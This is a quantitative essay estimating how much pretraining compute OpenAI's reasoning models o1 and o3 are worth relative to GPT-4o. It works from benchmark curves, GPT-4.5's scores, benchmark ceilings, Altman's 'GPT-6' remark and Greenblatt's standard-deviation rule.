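S = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b log₁₀ C))

Here y₀ is the lowest score and y₀ + L is the highest. The floor matters on GPQA because random guessing scores 25%. If a hypothetical older model with a tenth of GPT-4o's compute scored 30%, a floor of zero would give a slope of 0.81 between that model and GPT-4o, and a multiplier of 35 for o1. A floor of 25% would give a slope of 1.89 on the rescaled scores, and a multiplier of 7.

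The change is large because the older model's score of 30% is only 5 points above guessing. The curve with a floor counts only those 5 points as ability, whereas the simple curve counts all 30. GPT-4o's lead over the older model therefore looks much larger, and so does the gain from ten times the compute. The curve with a floor suits a multiple-choice test better, but it relies heavily on the older model's exact score, which may be off by several points.

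### GPT-4o's distance from the curve

The calculations so far put GPT-4o exactly on the curve. In a real fit it will be somewhat above or below. Let r be its residual, the difference between GPT-4o's actual log-odds and the curve's value at its compute. The multiplier is then

log₁₀ (multiplier) = (logit S_reasoning − logit S_base + r) / b

Suppose the curve predicts a score of 45% at GPT-4o's compute, but GPT-4o scores 49%. The residual is 0.16 in log-odds. With a slope of 1.31 per tenfold increase in compute, this raises the multiplier by a third, from 9 to 12. A reasoning model that scored the same as GPT-4o would get a multiplier of 1.3 despite showing no improvement.

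GPT-4o may well be above a curve fitted mostly to older models, because OpenAI had better training methods by 2024. Improvements that GPT-4o already had would then be counted, through the residual, as gains from reasoning training. One remedy is to set r to zero and so measure the distance along the curve from GPT-4o's score to o1's. This also removes most of the effect of an error in GPT-4o's compute, although the error can still affect the slope.

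With the residual left in, the multiplier depends heavily on GPT-4o's compute figure. Epoch AI used a range of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o when estimating OpenAI's spending, and its 2026 table gives no figure. If the original calculation used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a multiplier of 9 puts C_equivalent at 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the curve stays fixed, the multiplier is then 34 at the bottom of Epoch AI's range and 7 at the top.

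The 3.8 × 10²⁵ figure is also circular, because Epoch AI estimated it from GPT-4o's benchmark scores. It fitted sigmoids to other developers' models on several benchmarks, found the compute that matched GPT-4o's score on each, and took the median. It seems to have used the same method for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.5. In *Estimation*, a guide to its database, Epoch AI warns against including such figures in any analysis of how scores depend on compute. A model whose compute was estimated from its scores will tend to be close to the curve whatever its true compute was. If the 2025 fit included such points, the GPT curve partly reflects how other developers' models scale.

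In the same exercise, Epoch AI tested how well benchmark scores predict compute by hiding the known compute of several models and estimating it from their results. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. For example, it estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which actually used 10²⁴. An error of a factor of 2.2 in either direction would put the GPQA multiplier between 4 and 20. This range may be too narrow, because an estimate from one benchmark is probably less accurate than the median of several. Epoch AI did not estimate o1's training compute this way because it thought reasoning models might not follow the same curve, and the multiplier measures how far they depart from it.

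Noise in the scores adds a smaller error. Epoch AI ran most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and the Mock AIME and 8 times on MATH level 5. It still reports a standard error of 2 to 3 points for its GPQA scores, because more runs do not add more questions. If both scores are off by 3 points independently, the multiplier of 9 could easily be 6 or 13. The true effect is probably smaller because both models answered the same questions, so an unusually easy set would raise both scores.

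### Better methods and leaked questions

Between one GPT model and the next, OpenAI changed the amount of compute and also improved its data, network designs and training recipes. The curve attributes all of the improvement to compute, so it is steeper than a curve for models trained by a fixed method. A steeper curve gives a smaller multiplier, so Ho and Berg warn that their figures may understate the gain.

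The size of this bias depends on how fast methods improve. Epoch AI compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that used about as much training compute. The newer model scored much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from the compute curve of the non-reasoning GPT models that better methods cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

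Suppose two models on the curve are two years apart and differ tenfold in compute. If better methods double effective compute each year, they add another factor of 4, so the newer model has 40 times the effective compute. The curve includes only the factor of 10, which makes its slope log₁₀ 40 ≈ 1.6 times too steep. Correcting for this raises a multiplier of 9 to 9^1.6 ≈ 34. If better methods instead multiply effective compute by 5 each year, the newer model has 250 times the effective compute, and the corrected multiplier is about 190.

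The corrected figures estimate how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed with the methods of its day. This is the compute-equivalent gain, which holds everything but compute fixed. The uncorrected 9 is closer to the amount by which OpenAI would have had to scale up if its methods had kept improving as they had in the past.

The bias is probably smaller on GPQA than these examples suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that the best GPQA scores at a given level of compute stayed about the same across four consecutive periods ending in March 2025, while scores on MATH level 5 rose. If the GPT series followed the same pattern, the mathematics multipliers are the most likely to be too low. But their first period includes everything up to June 2024, so the comparison could miss earlier progress. It also covers only models with openly available parameters.

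Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, could bias the result either way. If newer GPT models had been trained on more of the questions than older ones, the curve would be too steep and the multiplier too low. If OpenAI had used some of the questions in o1's reasoning training, o1's score and the multiplier would both be too high. Questions in shared pretraining data would raise GPT-4o's score as well, so their effect would partly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence of contamination in leading models' scores on the 2025 AIME. That is mildly reassuring for mathematics, but the Mock AIME and MATH level 5 have different questions.

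### Epoch AI's confidence in the estimate

Ho and Berg call several features of their own method "quite suspicious". Besides the better methods, the possible contamination and the shortage of data, they point out that reasoning models score higher partly because they think for longer. The multiplier counts the benefit of that extra thinking as training compute. Ord uses their Claude data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* to argue that longer thinking accounts for most of the gain. Using GPT-4o as the starting model is another weakness, especially for o3.

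They nonetheless regard the results as fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement in algorithms, at least on some benchmarks. The calculations above support this for o1 on GPQA. The slope would have to be implausibly steep to bring o1's multiplier below about 4, and accounting for the neglected progress in training methods would raise the multiplier. The evidence that the gain was close to 10, rather than 30 or 100, is much weaker.

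They also suggest that the improvement on these benchmarks was plausibly larger than the Transformer's. A later newsletter from Epoch AI makes that comparison look doubtful, because the Transformer's measured advantage grew with scale. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives modern Transformers, including later training improvements, an advantage of more than 20,000 times. That extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and the newsletter expresses suspicion about it, but it shows that the ranking depends on the scale of the comparison.

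The newsletter still lists the gain from early reasoning models as roughly tenfold. It classes the estimate under "lines on a graph", a group of methods that fit trends to a handful of models and have sometimes gone badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Extending that fivefold monthly saving over a year gives a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. Epoch AI dismisses such results as outliers and relies on the middle of many estimates, but for o1 and o3 it has only three tests and a few pairs of models.

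## Converting scores that no pretrained model has reached

Epoch AI's multiplier of 9 for o1 depends on extending the curve beyond the scores that any non-reasoning GPT model had reached. When o1 came out, GPT-4o was the strongest of those models, scoring about 50% on GPQA Diamond and 9% on the 2024 AIME, while o1 scored 77% and 74%. Estimating the pretraining compute that would match o1 therefore requires assuming that the curve keeps its shape past its last point.

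Extrapolating from AIME scores can be very unreliable. Suppose an older model with a tenth of GPT-4o's compute had answered one of the 30 questions correctly. A sigmoid fitted to the two models' scores would put o1 at about 1,200 times GPT-4o's compute. If the older model had answered two correctly, the slope would be a third as steep and the multiplier would be nearly 2 billion. Scores at the bottom of the range are so close together that one lucky answer can determine the estimate.

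In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model much larger than GPT-4o. It scored between GPT-4o and o1 on both GPQA and the AIME, which adds a point to the curve in that range. In log-odds, its score is about 70% of the way from GPT-4o to o1 on GPQA and about halfway on the AIME.

### GPT-4.5's scores and compute

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the new model with GPT-4o on three of the four tests.

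| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | Gain, points | Gain, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53.6% | 71.4% | 17.8 | 0.77 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 36.7% | 27.4 | 1.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.7% | 38.0% | 7.3 | 0.32 |

Two of the GPT-4o scores differ from OpenAI's other figures for the model. The 53.6% on GPQA is close to the 54% OpenAI got with model-based marking, so this comparison probably used the same marking. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported 33.2% both before and after this comparison.

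GPT-4.5 differed from GPT-4o in more than scale. OpenAI attributes its improvement to more compute and data, but also to changes in the architecture and training algorithm and to new post-training methods that use data from smaller models. Extra compute alone would probably have raised the scores less, so a slope based on GPT-4.5 is likely too steep and gives multipliers that are too low.

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute. It said in the model's announcement that every new order of magnitude of compute brings new abilities, which hints at a factor of 10, but it didn't say relative to which model. Fortune (2025) reported outside guesses of up to 4 or 5 trillion parameters. Those guesses aren't enough to estimate the compute, which depends on how many of the parameters are active for each token and how much text OpenAI used.

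The figures in Epoch AI's list of large models imply a ratio of only 1.7, but they seem to come from benchmark scores, so using them here would be circular. With that ratio, o1's multiplier on GPQA would be about 2.

The hardware is better evidence. Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. If the chips achieved 35% of their peak speed, they performed between 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a middle of about 2.3 × 10²⁶. The same analysis estimates that GPT-4o used 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a middle of 2.2 × 10²⁵. The ratio of the two middles is about 10.

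Combining opposite ends of the ranges gives ratios as low as 2 and as high as 50, but either extreme would require several estimates to be wrong in the same direction. The cost of GPT-4.5's pretraining suggests a narrower range. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) assumes about $200 million in a worked example, but a footnote puts the cost slightly below the $500 million or so that xAI spent on Grok 4. At $2 per H100-hour, those two sums would buy about 6 and 14 times GPT-4o's compute. A ratio of 10 is a reasonable central guess, and 5 a reasonable low one.

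### Multipliers based on GPT-4.5

Let r be the ratio of GPT-4.5's compute to GPT-4o's. If log-odds rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then

log₁₀ (multiplier) = (log-odds gain of the reasoning model / log-odds gain of GPT-4.5) × log₁₀ r

The fraction is the reasoning model's gain over GPT-4o divided by GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4o, which is how many improvements the size of GPT-4.5's it would take to match the reasoning model. On the AIME, o1 is 3.34 units of log-odds above GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 is 1.73 above it, so the fraction is 1.93. If GPT-4.5 used 10 times GPT-4o's compute, the multiplier is 10^1.93 ≈ 85. If it used 5 times as much, the multiplier is 5^1.93 ≈ 22.

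The multipliers below are not published estimates. They apply this formula to OpenAI's scores with the two assumed values of r.

| Model and test | Steps from GPT-4o | Multiplier if r = 5 | Multiplier if r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, GPQA Diamond | 1.40 | 10 | 25 |
| o1, AIME 2024 | 1.93 | 22 | 85 |
| o1, SWE-bench Verified (48.9%) | 2.37 | 46 | 240 |
| o3 as released, GPQA Diamond | 1.90 | 21 | 79 |
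| o3 as released, AIME 2024 | 2.72 | 80 | 530 |
| o3 as released, SWE-bench Verified | 4.99 | 3,100 | 97,000 |

The step counts are more reliable than the multipliers because they don't depend on GPT-4.5's compute. Each multiplier is r raised to the number of steps, so uncertainty about r affects the estimates for o3 much more than those for o1. Halving r from 10 to 5 divides o1's GPQA multiplier by 2.6 and o3's SWE-bench multiplier by about 30.

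Small errors in GPT-4.5's scores also change the multipliers a lot. At r = 10, o1's GPQA multiplier is 25, but it would be 53 if GPT-4.5's true score was 3 points lower and 15 if it was 3 points higher. One more correct answer by GPT-4.5 on the AIME would lower the AIME multiplier from 85 to about 60, and one fewer would raise it to about 130. Allowing for guessing on GPQA only reduces the multiplier from 25 to 23 here, because both GPT models scored well above the 25% expected from guessing.

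The table also takes its scores from several OpenAI publications. OpenAI's later post on GPT-4.1 lists scores for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1 together. With those scores and r = 10, o1's multiplier is 21 on GPQA, 160 on the AIME and 40 on SWE-bench. The AIME multiplier is nearly double the one in the table because the post lists GPT-4o at 13.1% instead of 9.3%, a difference of about one question.

On GPQA, the scores in the table reproduce Epoch AI's multiplier of 9 if r is 4.8, so most of the difference between 9 and 25 could come from the compute figures. A multiplier of 9 corresponds to a slope of about 1.13 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute with the scores in the table, or 1.31 with Epoch AI's own scores. Both slopes are steeper than the 0.77 calculated from GPT-4.5's score at r = 10. Better training methods probably account for more of the improvement from the oldest GPT models to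 GPT-4o than from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, which would make a curve through the whole series, such as Epoch AI's, steeper.

Methods also improved between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. tmychow argues in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that a comparison of GPT-4.5 with the original GPT-4 should use effective compute, and tries the assumption that methods become four times as efficient every year. At that rate, the nine months between the releases of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would multiply efficiency by 2.8 and raise a tenfold compute ratio to 28. o1's multiplier would rise to about 110 on GPQA and 630 on the AIME. Nine months is probably too long, since Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's training began around May 2024, the month GPT-4o came out.

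A test on which GPT-4.5 beat o1 needs no extrapolation. On PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people, *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports 28% for GPT-4o, 55% for o1 and 78% for GPT-4.5. The same formula gives o1 a multiplier of 3.3 at r = 10 and 2.3 at r = 5. These multipliers are better supported than any in the table, but PersonQA measures recall of facts, which was unlikely to be where reasoning training helped most.

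### SWE-bench Verified and the problem of ceilings

The SWE-bench multipliers are too unstable to use. GPT-4.5 gained only 7.3 points, so changing any score by a few points changes the multipliers greatly. With o1's lower published score, about 41%, its multiplier at r = 10 falls from 240 to 24. If GPT-4o scored 33.2% instead of 30.7%, o3's multiplier would rise from 97,000 to 15 million.

OpenAI's scores for o3-mini vary by more than those few points, from 61.0% in the GPT-4.5 announcement to 49.3% in the GPT-4.1 post. OpenAI labelled the earlier SWE-bench scores its best internal results, so a better scaffold may explain the difference. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores also rose significantly in February 2026, when the organisation upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits. If a curve mixed results from before and after that upgrade, some of the apparent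 improvement in models would come from better testing.

All these multipliers also assume that a perfect model would score 100%. The 82 faulty problems from OpenAI's 2026 audit make that doubtful for SWE-bench Verified. In 35.5% of the problems it reviewed, OpenAI found tests that require details the issue never mentions. For example, one issue is a request to make a program read Python's type annotations. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features outside the issue. One problem describes a single mathematical bug, but its tests also cover fixes for two others.

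If no model could pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and o3's 69.1% would be 14.5 points below the maximum instead of 30.9. Using that ceiling in the sigmoid raises o3's multiplier at r = 10 from 97,000 to about 660,000. o1's score is further from the ceiling, so its multiplier rises only from 240 to 280.

The ceiling isn't fixed, however. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue never specified. GPT-5.2's chain of thought contained the parameter and roughly which release had introduced it. A model trained on a project's later history can pass tests that a better programmer without that information would fail. The highest possible score therefore depends on each model's training data, so one curve can't describe every model.

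Flat scores alone don't show that models have reached a benchmark's ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) distinguishes stagnation, in which the top models are statistically indistinguishable, from saturation, in which they are also near the highest attainable score. It adds that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice. In the six months before OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each problem in the audit. It then recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since checked that test for similar flaws.

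GPQA's ceiling is high. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 96.0% for Astra and 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Artificial Analysis independently measured 96.3% for Astra. Unless the models memorised some wrong answers, at most about eight of the 198 questions can have a faulty answer key.

In early 2025 nobody could be sure of that. Someone who guessed that 15% of the questions were faulty would have set the ceiling at 85%, just above the released o3's 83.3%, and got a multiplier of about 970 for o3 at r = 10. A ceiling of 96% gives a multiplier of 96, and a ceiling of 100% gives 79. For o1, the same three ceilings give 38, 27 and 25 respectively. The choice of ceiling can largely determine the result for a model near the top of the range, though it hardly matters for one in the middle.

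The AIME seems to have no such problem. OpenAI reports that o3 solved 98.4% of the 2025 exam with a Python interpreter. The 2024 exam has different questions, but the same organisation sets both and every answer is a single whole number, so the 2024 exam's ceiling is unlikely to be much lower.

### What a large multiplier can mean

Taken literally, o1's multiplier on the AIME is a forecast that OpenAI could have matched its score by training a model like GPT-4o with 85 times the compute. That run would use 8.5 times as much compute as GPT-4.5's. Based on the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, GPT-4.5's run took about 185 million H100-hours, or $370 million at $2 an hour. The larger run would therefore cost around $3 billion. Matching o3 on the AIME would cost about $20 billion, and matching it on SWE-bench Verified would cost $3.6 trillion.

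Training text would run short as well as money. By the usual rule, a balanced model's size and training text both grow with the square root of compute. If GPT-4o was trained on about as much text as Llama 3.1 405B, some 16 trillion tokens, a run with 85 times the compute would need about 150 trillion. The multiplier for o3 on the AIME would require 370 trillion, and the one on SWE-bench 5,000 trillion.

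Epoch AI says the compute implied by a very large multiplier may be a "purely fictional hypothetical", because there isn't enough data for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's. A developer could add text written by other models, but Epoch AI expects this to change how performance scales, so a curve fitted to earlier models would no longer apply. If reasoning models wrote the extra text, the larger model would also not be a fair non-reasoning comparison.

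The forecast is reasonable for o1 on GPQA, where the curve extends only two fifths of a step beyond GPT-4.5. It becomes less reliable the further the curve extends, and for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, four steps beyond GPT-4.5, it has no practical meaning.

One can also treat the multiplier as an index of how far a model has moved along a test's curve. The data limit doesn't matter then, because nobody has to be able to carry out the run. The index is useful for comparing models on one test. The logarithm of o3's multiplier is 1.35 times that of o1's on GPQA and 1.41 times on the AIME, whatever compute GPT-4.5 used. But the index adds no information about cost to what the slope already gave, so a multiplier of 97,000 isn't evidence that OpenAI cut its costs by a factor of 97,000.

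The multiplier could also be a lower bound, and for o1 the simplest argument for this doesn't need a slope. GPT-4.5 used r times GPT-4o's compute and still scored below o1 on GPQA and the AIME, so matching o1 would have taken a multiplier of more than r. If r was between 5 and 10, the multiplier was more than 5. The AIME supports this strongly, because o1 scored twice as high as GPT-4.5. The evidence from GPQA is weaker, because the 6-point gap is only two or three times the usual standard error of a single score.

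There are also reasons to treat the extrapolated figures as lower bounds. The new methods in GPT-4.5 made the slope steeper than compute alone would have, a ceiling below 100% would raise the multipliers, and a shortage of text would make further scaling less effective. The main objection is that OpenAI may have used GPT-4.5's compute badly. Two months after releasing the model, OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many key capabilities at a much lower cost, and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service that July. If better tuning would have raised GPT-4.5's scores, the slope is too flat and the multipliers are too high.

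That objection applies more strongly to the extrapolated numbers than to the simple bound, because better tuning would have had to double GPT-4.5's AIME score to match o1's.

### Later non-reasoning models as comparators

More recent non-reasoning models could add points to the curve, but many of them improved for reasons unrelated to scale. GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, above the 41.0% that the same post gives for o1. GPT-4.1 also cost developers less than GPT-4o, so it probably has no more active parameters. Treating it as an ordinary point on the compute curve would give o1 a multiplier of around 1 on this test.

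OpenAI attributes GPT-4.1's progress to improvements in exploring a code repository, finishing tasks and writing code that runs. It also trained the model to write its changes in standard editing formats. A bigger training run may not have contributed. GPT-4.1 passed o1 on software repair without being a reasoning model, but we can't infer from this how much pretraining compute that would have taken without the extra tuning.

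Some models are also hard to classify as either ordinary or reasoning models. A model trained partly on a reasoning model's solutions, as DeepSeek-V3 was, can learn to work step by step even though its maker doesn't call it a reasoning model. Users can run Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking switched off, but Epoch AI found that in this mode it still wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

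Reasoning models probably influenced GPT-4.5 less than its successors, because its main training run seems to have ended in September 2024, the month OpenAI released o1-preview. The public web would have contained almost no text from reasoning models by then. But OpenAI had such models in-house, and it has not said which smaller models' data it used in post-training. If early versions of o1 were among them, part of GPT-4.5's gain on the AIME came from reasoning research, which makes the slope too steep and the mathematics multipliers too low.

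Whether to include models trained on reasoning data depends on the purpose. An estimate of what reasoning training added to the methods of 2024 should exclude them. A forecast of what a developer could achieve today without long chains of thought should include them, but the result is then no longer a multiplier for pretraining alone.

### Why GPT-5 did not extend the curve

A non-reasoning model well above GPT-4.5's scale would have been the best check on all these extrapolations. But according to Epoch AI, OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though every earlier GPT model had used more than the one before.

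According to Epoch AI, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until about September 2024. Reasoning methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and far cheaper. In its example, a developer could get the same overall performance from $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training as from $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training.

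The example assumes that reasoning methods cut the pretraining compute needed by a factor of 10. Epoch AI describes that factor as a rough figure, based on limited data, that varies by benchmark. It is probably the estimate that Ho and Berg derived from o1 and similar models, so the example doesn't independently confirm their result. GPT-5 itself is slightly better evidence. If GPT-4.5 used 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and GPT-5 used the 6.6 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI later estimated, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less than a third of the compute, though other improvements could account for some of that.

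Post-training was cheaper, but applying it to GPT-4.5 might have produced a better model still. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to do this. Reasoning training takes many experiments, and each one is slower and more expensive on a larger model. It also needs suitable problems, which take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and the public had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model would also be cheaper to run, although Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

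Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a similar account, based partly on a researcher named Lohn, who thinks companies must divide their computing power between pretraining, post-training and inference. It adds that companies did not have enough computing power in one place to do a much larger run efficiently. OpenAI could have waited another year and scaled up, but competitors would have released better models in the meantime.

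Other developers also held back. Epoch AI estimates that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. A few runs were much bigger, but greater size did not reliably bring better results. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, passed that threshold without clearly beating its best rivals. There are therefore very few data points showing what pretraining alone can do at 10 or 100 times GPT-4o's scale.

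Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would soon cost about as much as pretraining, and its compute could not keep growing so fast for much more than a year. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It also warned that training compute was becoming harder to define, because a developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count toward the smaller model's total.

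GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. OpenAI attributes its abilities to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together. Astra also writes out its reasoning, so even an exact figure for its compute would not provide the missing data point for a non-reasoning model.

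## Estimates from model generations and human rankings

Some estimates of the jump don't rely on fitting a compute curve. Sam Altman compared it with the step from one GPT generation to the next. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has a rule of thumb for converting how a model ranks among people into effective compute, and OpenAI has published such rankings for o1 and o3 on Codeforces. Both approaches give much larger multipliers than Epoch AI's factor of about 10, but they rest on less evidence.

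### Altman's comparison with GPT-6

Altman made his remark in Tokyo on 3 February 2025, while he and a colleague were taking questions from university executives and three dozen students (University of Tokyo, *UTokyo hosts OpenAI’s Sam Altman for talk event with students*, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO says merging LLM scaling and reasoning may bring new scientific* quotes him as saying that reasoning models reach scores on many benchmarks that OpenAI would not have expected "until GPT 6" in the "old world" of pretraining alone. He said the new models were much smaller than a GPT-6 would have been, but that the new method "doesn't get better at everything", only in certain dimensions.

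GPT-4 was the newest whole-numbered model at the time, so Altman meant a hypothetical model two generations later, built in the old way. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes an OpenAI video in which a speaker says the company treated each major GPT number as a 100-fold increment in compute. Altman has also put the factor very close to 100. Two generations would therefore take 100 × 100 = 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. GPT-4o may have used up to five times as much compute as GPT-4, so the multiplier from GPT-4o is between 2,000 and 10,000.

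If a full GPT version number means 100 times the pretraining compute, half a number should mean the square root of that, or 10 times. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher with early access to the model, who wrote that GPT-4.5 had 10 times GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, says in the video that the company was "aiming for another 10x jump". Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* gets the same factor by assuming five times the parameters and twice the data, though it had no released numbers to use.

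The convention also roughly fits the previous generation. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule. The outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute is about 65 times that.

It is less clear whether the factor of 100 includes better training methods. According to TubeGraph, which publishes machine-made summaries of podcasts, OpenAI's former chief research officer Bob McGrew said that each generation took 100 times the effective compute, a measure that counts gains from better methods. If so, a GPT-6 would be equivalent to a GPT-4 with 10,000 times the compute. But if the 100 is raw compute, and better methods add, say, a factor of 5 per generation, the equivalent is 500² = 250,000 times, because the compute-equivalent gain holds methods fixed and so must include that extra factor. The estimates for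 GPT-3 and GPT-4 favour the second reading, because they put the increase in raw compute alone at a factor of 65. Even so, 10,000 is the natural figure to take from Altman's remark, since he was speaking loosely and nobody knows the extra factor.

### An expectation, not a measurement

If Altman was right, the compute needed could be anywhere between 100 and 10,000 times GPT-4's. He said the score would not have come "until" GPT-6, which implies that GPT-5, at 100 times GPT-4's compute, would have missed it and GPT-6, at 10,000 times, would have reached it.

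He also did not name the benchmarks or say what OpenAI had predicted for them. OpenAI is good at predicting test loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next token in text it hasn't seen. In the GPT-4.5 video, a speaker says that loss falls predictably with scale and that lower loss brings greater intelligence in ways he calls intangible and mysterious. Lockwood comments that the relationship between loss and perceived quality isn't straightforward. Forecasting that GPT-6 would reach a certain AIME score requires going from loss to capability, and that step is poorly understood.

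Nobody could have checked the forecast by training the model, because a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $320 billion at the price per FLOP assumed earlier for GPT-4.5. Later model names can't be used to check it either. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a higher number no longer meant more compute. GPT-6 Astra is not the model Altman had in mind, despite its name.

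GPT-4.5 allows a rough test. If GPT-4o counts as 4.0 and GPT-4.5 as 4.5, each log-odds gain as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 adds 0.5 to the version number. The figures below come from applying this scale to OpenAI's scores and are not published estimates.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| o3 as released | 4.9 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
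| o3 as previewed | 5.2 | 5.6 | 6.7 |

When Altman spoke, OpenAI had previewed o3 but not released it, so the last row is probably the fairest to him. In that row, o3 is above GPT-5 on science and mathematics, and above GPT-6 only on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-4.5's small gain makes the scale very unstable. The preview's AIME and GPQA scores also probably come from majority votes, which overstate o3's position here. If GPT-4o should be numbered above 4.0 because it had more compute than GPT-4, every entry in the table falls. Under the looser reading, in which GPT-5 would have fallen short, the claim is plausible for the previewed o3 but hard to defend for o1 on any of these tests except perhaps SWE-bench Verified.

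Altman's caveat is easier to confirm. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o gave false answers 61.8% of the time, GPT-4.5 37.1% and o1 44%. On the same scale, o1 would be a GPT-4.4, with a compute multiplier of about 5 if half a version number is a factor of 10. o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, at 80.3%, but small models store fewer facts, so its result is weak evidence about o3. Still, a GPT-6 made by scaling up pretraining would surely have learned more facts than GPT-4o, whereas reasoning training can raise a model's mathematics scores by a generation without teaching it many new facts.

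McGrew made a more modest comparison when GPT-4.5 came out, writing that o1 was better than GPT-4.5 on most problems. He concluded that pretraining was not the best use of compute in 2025, but expected it to become worthwhile again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out. By the convention, his comparison implies a multiplier above 10 on those problems, a lower bound like the one from GPT-4.5's GPQA and AIME scores. Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* similarly reports that he expected progress in 2025 to come mainly from reasoning, with diminishing returns from pretraining.

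Karpathy's experience suggests another problem with version numbers. He found GPT-4.5 slightly better at everything, but in ways that were hard to point to, and he remembered similar trouble finding prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5. When he asked readers to choose between answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, they preferred GPT-4o in four of five rounds. If people barely notice half a generation's improvement in ordinary use, "GPT-6 level" is a poor description of what a user would notice, even if it accurately describes performance on a mathematics exam.

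### Greenblatt's standard-deviation rule

Greenblatt sets out his rule in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which is mostly about what would happen after AI systems automate AI research. He guesses that a tenfold increase in effective compute allows three times as many copies of a model, running 1.25 times as fast, and improves quality by about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) on the human scale. An SD measures how widely people differ. If ability in a profession follows a bell curve, someone one SD above the median beats 84% of the others, and someone two SDs above beats 98%. Greenblatt says the 1.2 sounds more precise than it is, and that his actual estimate is a bit above 1 "with huge error bars".

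If s is the number of SDs gained per tenfold increase in effective compute, and z is a model's distance from the human median in SDs, the rule gives

log₁₀ (multiplier) = (z_reasoning − z_base) / s

Codeforces is the obvious test because OpenAI has published percentiles for all the models. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* also reports a rating of 2,724 for an early version of o3.

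| Model | Rating | Percentile | SDs from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | −1.23 |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62nd | 0.31 |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th | 1.23 |
| o3 (early version) | 2,724 | 99.8th | 2.88 |

The jump from GPT-4o to o1 is 2.45 SDs. At 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude of pretraining compute, that equals 2.04 orders of magnitude, or 110 times the compute. At 1.0 SD per order of magnitude, it equals about 280 times. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 is 4.10 SDs, which equals 2,600 times the compute at the 1.2 rate and 13,000 times at the 1.0 rate.

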